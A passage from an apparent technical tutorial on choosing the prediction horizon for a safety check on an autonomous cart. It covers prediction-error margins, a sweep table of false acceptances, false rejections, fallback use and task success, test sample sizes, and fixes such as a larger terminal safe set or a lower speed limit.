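- The runs should include hard braking and some plans that the check itself chose, because a search tends to pick plans that exploit the model's errors.

Suppose that in 99 per cent of runs the cart is at most 0.3 metres beyond its predicted position after 2 seconds, 0.6 metres after 3 and 1.5 metres after 4.

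These errors limit the horizon because the margin must cover them and still leave the cart room to work. If the cart has to stop within 0.8 metres of a loading bay, the margin can't be larger than that, which limits the horizon to about 3.2 seconds. The check must also find a plan from states known to be safe, and the solver must finish in time even on difficult problems with all the cart's other software running. If the solver can do this for horizons up to 3.5 seconds, prediction error sets the limit, and the candidate horizons are between 2.6 and 3.2 seconds.

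Finally, sweep the horizon under disturbances and record the four rates. Every horizon should face the same starting states, proposed actions and random disturbances, with the margins recalculated each time. It helps to include horizons outside the range, since the calculated limits may be wrong. A sweep might give these results:

| Horizon | False acceptances | False rejections | Fallback use | Task success |
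|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 0.1% | 24% | 3% | 71% |
| 2.6 s | 0.1% | 7% | 1% | 95% |
| 3.2 s | 0.3% | 5% | 2% | 96% |
| 4.0 s | 1.2% | 12% | 9% | 88% |

For a heavy cart, a horizon of 2.6 seconds is better than one of 3.2 seconds. The longer horizon raises task success by one percentage point, but the check then passes three times as many unsafe actions.

Differences between such small rates take many tests to establish. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-acceptance rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 independent unsafe proposals, all of which the check must stop. A normal policy may rarely propose anything unsafe, so the designer may need a deliberately bad one, like the driver who swerved towards the walls in the test by Tearle and colleagues. The horizon that performs best in a sweep also needs a fresh test with new disturbances, because its result is partly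 luck.

### When no horizon is long enough and still usable

Sometimes a safety check needs to look further ahead than its model can usefully predict. Suppose the cart needs a horizon of at least 2.6 seconds, but its model is worse and its predictions are usable for only 1.5 seconds. No horizon works in this case, so the designer has to change something else.

A more accurate model extends the usable horizon, but only slightly if the model amplifies earlier errors. If the margins grow mainly because the plan is a fixed list of actions, adding feedback to the plan is usually easier than improving the model.

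A larger terminal safe set shortens the horizon the check needs. Suppose tests show that the cart can always stop from 5 m/s within 3.2 metres, even on a wet floor. The designer can then add to the set every state with at most that speed and at least that much room. The plan only has to slow the cart from 10 to 5 m/s, which takes 1.25 seconds on a wet floor, or 1.35 with the delay, and so fits within the usable 1.5 seconds. The rest of the stop now depends on the braking tests instead of the model, so the tests have to cover the worst floor the cart will drive on.

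The remaining option is to slow the system down. With 0.1 seconds of delay, a horizon of 1.5 seconds leaves 1.4 seconds to brake at 4 m/s², so the cart's top speed would have to fall by almost half, to 5.6 m/s. But this requires no new model, plan or terminal set, and the designer can raise the speed limit again as the predictions improve.
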